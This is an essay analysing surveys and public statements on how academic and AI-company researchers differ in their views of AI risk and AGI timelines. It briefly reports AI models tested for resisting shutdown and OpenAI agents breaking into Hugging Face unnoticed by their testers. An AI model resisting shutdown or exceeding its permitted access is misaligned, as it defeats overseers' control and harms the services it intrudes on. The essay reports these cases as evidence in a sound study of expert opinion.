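The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found them through the programmes of 21 AI conferences, some of which dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the sample includes people from outside computer science.

Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Despite their greater optimism, the experts were much closer to the public on regulation, and more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

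University and company experts differed more clearly over whether to trust AI companies. About six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten experts at private companies. The university figure is consistent with the October 2023 Axios poll, in which most computer science professors said company leaders were disingenuous in calling for regulation.

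Four in ten is still a lot of distrust from people who work in the industry. Pew asked about American companies in general, so some of them may have been thinking of their competitors. The question also wasn't about AGI, so a respondent who distrusted companies for selling face recognition to the police would have given the same answer as one who feared losing control of AGI.

If these answers are typical, the two groups disagree less about how dangerous AI is than about who can handle the danger. That could easily lead them to different views on policy. For example, a professor and a Google engineer might both put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, but the engineer might think her company's testing is good enough while the professor wants a government inspector to repeat it.

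### Lab staff and academics on safety practices

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 specialists from AI companies (including frontier labs), universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fifty-one people replied, including 25 from the companies and 13 from universities.

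Company staff agreed most strongly with the safety practices, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The difference between company staff and academics is equivalent to 38 out of every 100 answers moving up one step, for example from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree".

Schuett and colleagues report that there is less than a one in a thousand chance of getting such a difference by luck. This is too confident. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first scores higher. Twenty-five company employees and 13 academics make 325 pairs, so the count could not be higher than 325, but the published figure is 325,295. The team must have treated each rating as coming from a different person, so one unenthusiastic academic who rated 45 statements counted as 45 academics. The difference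 is real for the people who answered, but it is weak evidence about anyone else.

No single statement produced a significant difference between the groups. Still, the larger gaps are interesting:

| What companies should do | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let other AI companies scrutinise them | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
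| Tell a government body before releasing a powerful system | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Company staff were also somewhat less supportive than other respondents of pausing development after discovering dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). Overall, they favored oversight by other experts more than the other respondents did, and favored measures that would involve the state or stop their work less. This pattern is plausible and fits Pew's finding on trust. But some of the largest gaps across 50 statements will be due to chance, and with only 13 academics, two or three people could have produced most of these gaps.

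The two groups also agreed on much. Ninety-eight per cent of all respondents thought companies should assess the risks of a system before releasing it and let outsiders audit their models. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was so high partly because the statements were abstract. "Third-party model audits" are easier to support than a rule that lets a named auditor delay a product for three months.

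The team chose company employees who knew about AGI safety and governance, so they were not typical engineers. It admits that it probably favoured people it already knew. Many of the company respondents presumably worked on the kinds of measures they were rating, so it would have been odd for them to reject those measures. The academics were specialists too, so their answers are weak evidence of what professors who work on computer graphics or databases think.

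### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run a panel of AI experts since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 members from industry, universities and elsewhere, who make precise monthly forecasts that the institute can later check. Roughly a fifth are computer scientists, and the others include economists and policy specialists. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the study, argues that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to guide policy, but most of his objections don't apply to forecasts for 2030 that can be checked against what happens.

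The panel's best-known results cover a broad group of experts together, so they can't show how professors differ from company employees. Portfolio reports that the median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the frontier labs do, and that the public expects less still. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 per cent.

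In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among answers that assumed AGI would arrive this century, the experts' median date was 2050. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the AGI era might have begun, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr.

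Part of this roughly 24-year gap comes from the panel's definition, which would exclude a system that did most office work well but was worse than a good judge or a good psychotherapist. Brockman may have had something easier in mind. But definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, since the panel's forecasts of specific events were also more modest than the leaders'. The panel's slower forecasts are not necessarily better, because the institute has warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on AI tests.

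The experts also disagree widely among themselves. In 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. In none of these studies is the gap between university and company researchers nearly that large.

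The institute first described one of the panel's best-known numbers, 23 per cent, as the chance that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, objected that the experts had not been asked for a probability. They had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario best matched reality. An expert who was sure that progress would fall between two scenarios, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would give almost the same answer as one who saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording.

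### What company staff said in 2026

The rest of the evidence on company researchers comes from people who chose to speak publicly or were selected for interviews. An "AI insider" in a headline could be an executive, a safety researcher or an ordinary engineer, and these groups have different reasons to speak.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on 12 September for the industry to slow down and let outsiders evaluate its models, and Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing the company's development. Both companies still kept releasing new models to compete for customers, although OpenAI postponed a more powerful one, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish newspaper report. The report also describes pressure on the industry from the Trump administration to stay ahead of China. Executives' public statements are therefore a poor guide to how likely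 they think a catastrophe is.

Safety researchers have given the most specific numbers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. In response, the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams, whom Insider.gr does not name, said publicly that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade.

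This claim is stronger than a comparison with the AI Impacts results suggests. In December 2024, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, but their question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and usually had no time limit. A researcher who gave 10 per cent to both outcomes combined would have to give a lower probability to literal extinction by 2036.

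Other statements are less unusual than the headlines made them seem. Palisade Research, the non-profit that had tested whether AI models resist shutdown, published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one Google DeepMind researcher put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that number absurdly high. About half of the researchers who answered a similar question in the AI Impacts survey also gave at least 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. His estimate is further from the middle of the profession, since only 26 per cent of the survey's respondents gave a chance of 25 per cent or more.

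Palisade says it found speakers through its own contacts, and that those who agreed were mostly people who had views they wanted to share. Safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and has so far published 12. It broadly agrees with Coxon, and the only one of the 12 speakers from Anthropic, former employee Jeffrey Ladish, went on to lead Palisade. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed insiders are seriously worried, but they can't show how many.

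Much less is on record about the views of ordinary engineers. The best evidence is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Safety teams are probably too small to account for all the signatures, so other staff probably signed too. The share of employees who signed is much harder to work out, because the total depends on which companies to include and whether to count sales staff. The signatories would be about 5 per cent of a workforce of 20,000 but 22 per cent of a workforce of 5,000.

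As with the professors' letters, those who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking randomly selected frontier lab employees for a probability, so the claim that company researchers are more worried than academics is a guess based on the people who spoke up.

### Possible reasons for a difference

If such a survey found that staff at the frontier labs were more concerned, or at least expected AGI sooner, there could be more than one reason. Company staff might be right because they know more, or people who already hold those views might be more likely to join such companies.

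Company researchers use new systems months before anybody else, so they could be reacting to things academics haven't seen. If so, academics' views should move closer to theirs once a system comes out. Something like this happened in 2023, when the average forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts survey moved twelve years earlier after the launch of ChatGPT. ChatGPT also changed Yoshua Bengio's mind about the danger. But no one tracked company researchers' forecasts over the same period, so it is impossible to tell whether any gap between the two groups closed.

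Company researchers also seem to learn less about AGI risk from their access to unreleased models than one might expect. The OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe told Palisade that the leading labs are running a race almost blindfolded, and that people can only guess whether it will end with a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death. The researchers who tested OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not know that the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. People with similar access also give very different odds of extinction, and they ought to agree more if the unreleased models contained clear evidence about it.

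Doctoral students who expect AGI by 2030 have much more reason to apply to a company whose stated aim is to build it than students who think AGI is a fantasy. The companies could therefore fill up with people who expect AGI soon, even if working there changed nobody's mind. Sarma and colleagues mention a similar problem in expert surveys, which may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

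Statements by staff support this. The Google DeepMind researcher who gave the 10 per cent estimate said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Somebody who saw no risk would not have that reason to take the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says senior people at the labs see themselves as the good side and believe things would be worse if they stopped.

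Departures have the opposite effect, because each resignation over the dangers, such as Coxon's and Ladish's, makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average. The best test would be to survey doctoral students before they take their first jobs and again three years later. If those who later joined labs already expected AGI sooner than their classmates did in the first survey, self-selection would explain at least that part of the gap.

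An engineer at a frontier lab may own company shares worth several times her salary. These shares gain value if investors think the company's AI will soon be enormously powerful, and lose value if a government stops its development. She therefore has a financial reason to exaggerate what AI can do and to play down any danger that would justify a halt.

The survey results fit this reasonably well, though they are limited. Company researchers gave slightly more weight to good outcomes than academics did, and the lab staff in the 2023 GovAI survey seemed less keen on pauses and on telling governments about new systems. The warnings are harder to explain by financial interest. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares had vested, so he presumably gave up a large sum. An employee who signs a letter calling for a slowdown also risks lowering the value of her own shares.

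The companies' own statements are more ambiguous. Yeni Akit reports that Anthropic planned to warn potential investors that advanced AI could create "catastrophic or existential risks". Companies that sell shares to the public routinely list everything that could go badly wrong, because investors may sue over a risk they weren't told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes, though a critic could see it as advertising. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind sensibly encouraged viewers of her interview with Palisade to be suspicious of her, since a lab pays her.

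University researchers win respect by publishing results that others can check, and many of them learned from the AI winters to avoid grand predictions. A forecast of human extinction is very hard to check. Staff at frontier labs, by contrast, work with people who discuss AGI as a project with a schedule. An academic and a lab employee with the same private doubts could therefore speak about them very differently. The equal medians in the anonymous 2023 survey are consistent with the two groups differing more in what they say publicly than in what they think, but they are equally consistent with the groups not differing at all.

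The labs are also becoming more closed. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Palisade that the company had turned inwards before her departure, and that constant reorganisations made it harder to influence the direction of the technology. This and the fall in publications leave academics with less evidence, so a professor who remains unconvinced may be judging reasonably from what she is allowed to see.

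**Company funding of universities.** In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compare the industry's behaviour with that of tobacco companies, as Casper and colleagues later did. Many professors also depend on companies for computing power or early access to models, and some, like Dawn Song, hold a second job at a company.

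Such funding could make academics less critical of the companies. It has clearly not made most of them trusting, since university experts in Pew's survey had less confidence in companies than company employees did. They might be even more critical without the money, but nobody has compared funded and unfunded professors' views on AGI risk.

Company funding may affect what academics study more than what they say. If a company pays a professor and her students to make models more efficient, they may never have thought about extinction risk by the time they answer a survey about it, even if the company never discouraged them from discussing it. That would fit the 2022 interviews, in which most researchers had hardly considered the subject, although universities gave them little reason to consider it, whoever funded their work.

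### Researchers who moved

If employers shaped opinions strongly, people should change their views when they change jobs. The best-known cases point in different directions.

Geoffrey Hinton held back from criticising AI companies in public until he left Google in 2023. His employer affected what he said, and other employees may be more worried than they sound. But Hinton was 75 when he left and had spent decades as an academic before joining Google, so a younger engineer who depends on the salary might stay silent for much longer.

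Yann LeCun's scepticism about AGI risk does not appear to have changed with his employer or his financial interest. He dismissed the risk while he was at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, and he still dismisses it now that he runs a company that competes with them. He has remained a professor at New York University throughout.

Less famous researchers who left OpenAI disagree just as much. Kokotajlo says a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem, when any one of them could stop on its own. Ladish, who left Anthropic, wants real government oversight.

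Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI, came to a very different conclusion. She is now at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the technology industry. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she told WIRED that people often discuss the risk of extinction without quantifiable evidence. She worries instead that companies will put unreliable AI into nuclear operations, where it could cause catastrophic failures. Such failures wouldn't require AGI, and a regulator could start preventing them now.

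Journalists and campaigners picked most of these people because they had something striking to say, so counting them on each side wouldn't show how common each view is. But people who have worked on safety at a frontier lab don't all reach the same view. Khlaaf and Irving both had inside experience of OpenAI, yet Khlaaf thinks the case for extinction risk lacks evidence, while Irving puts the odds of extinction at about even.
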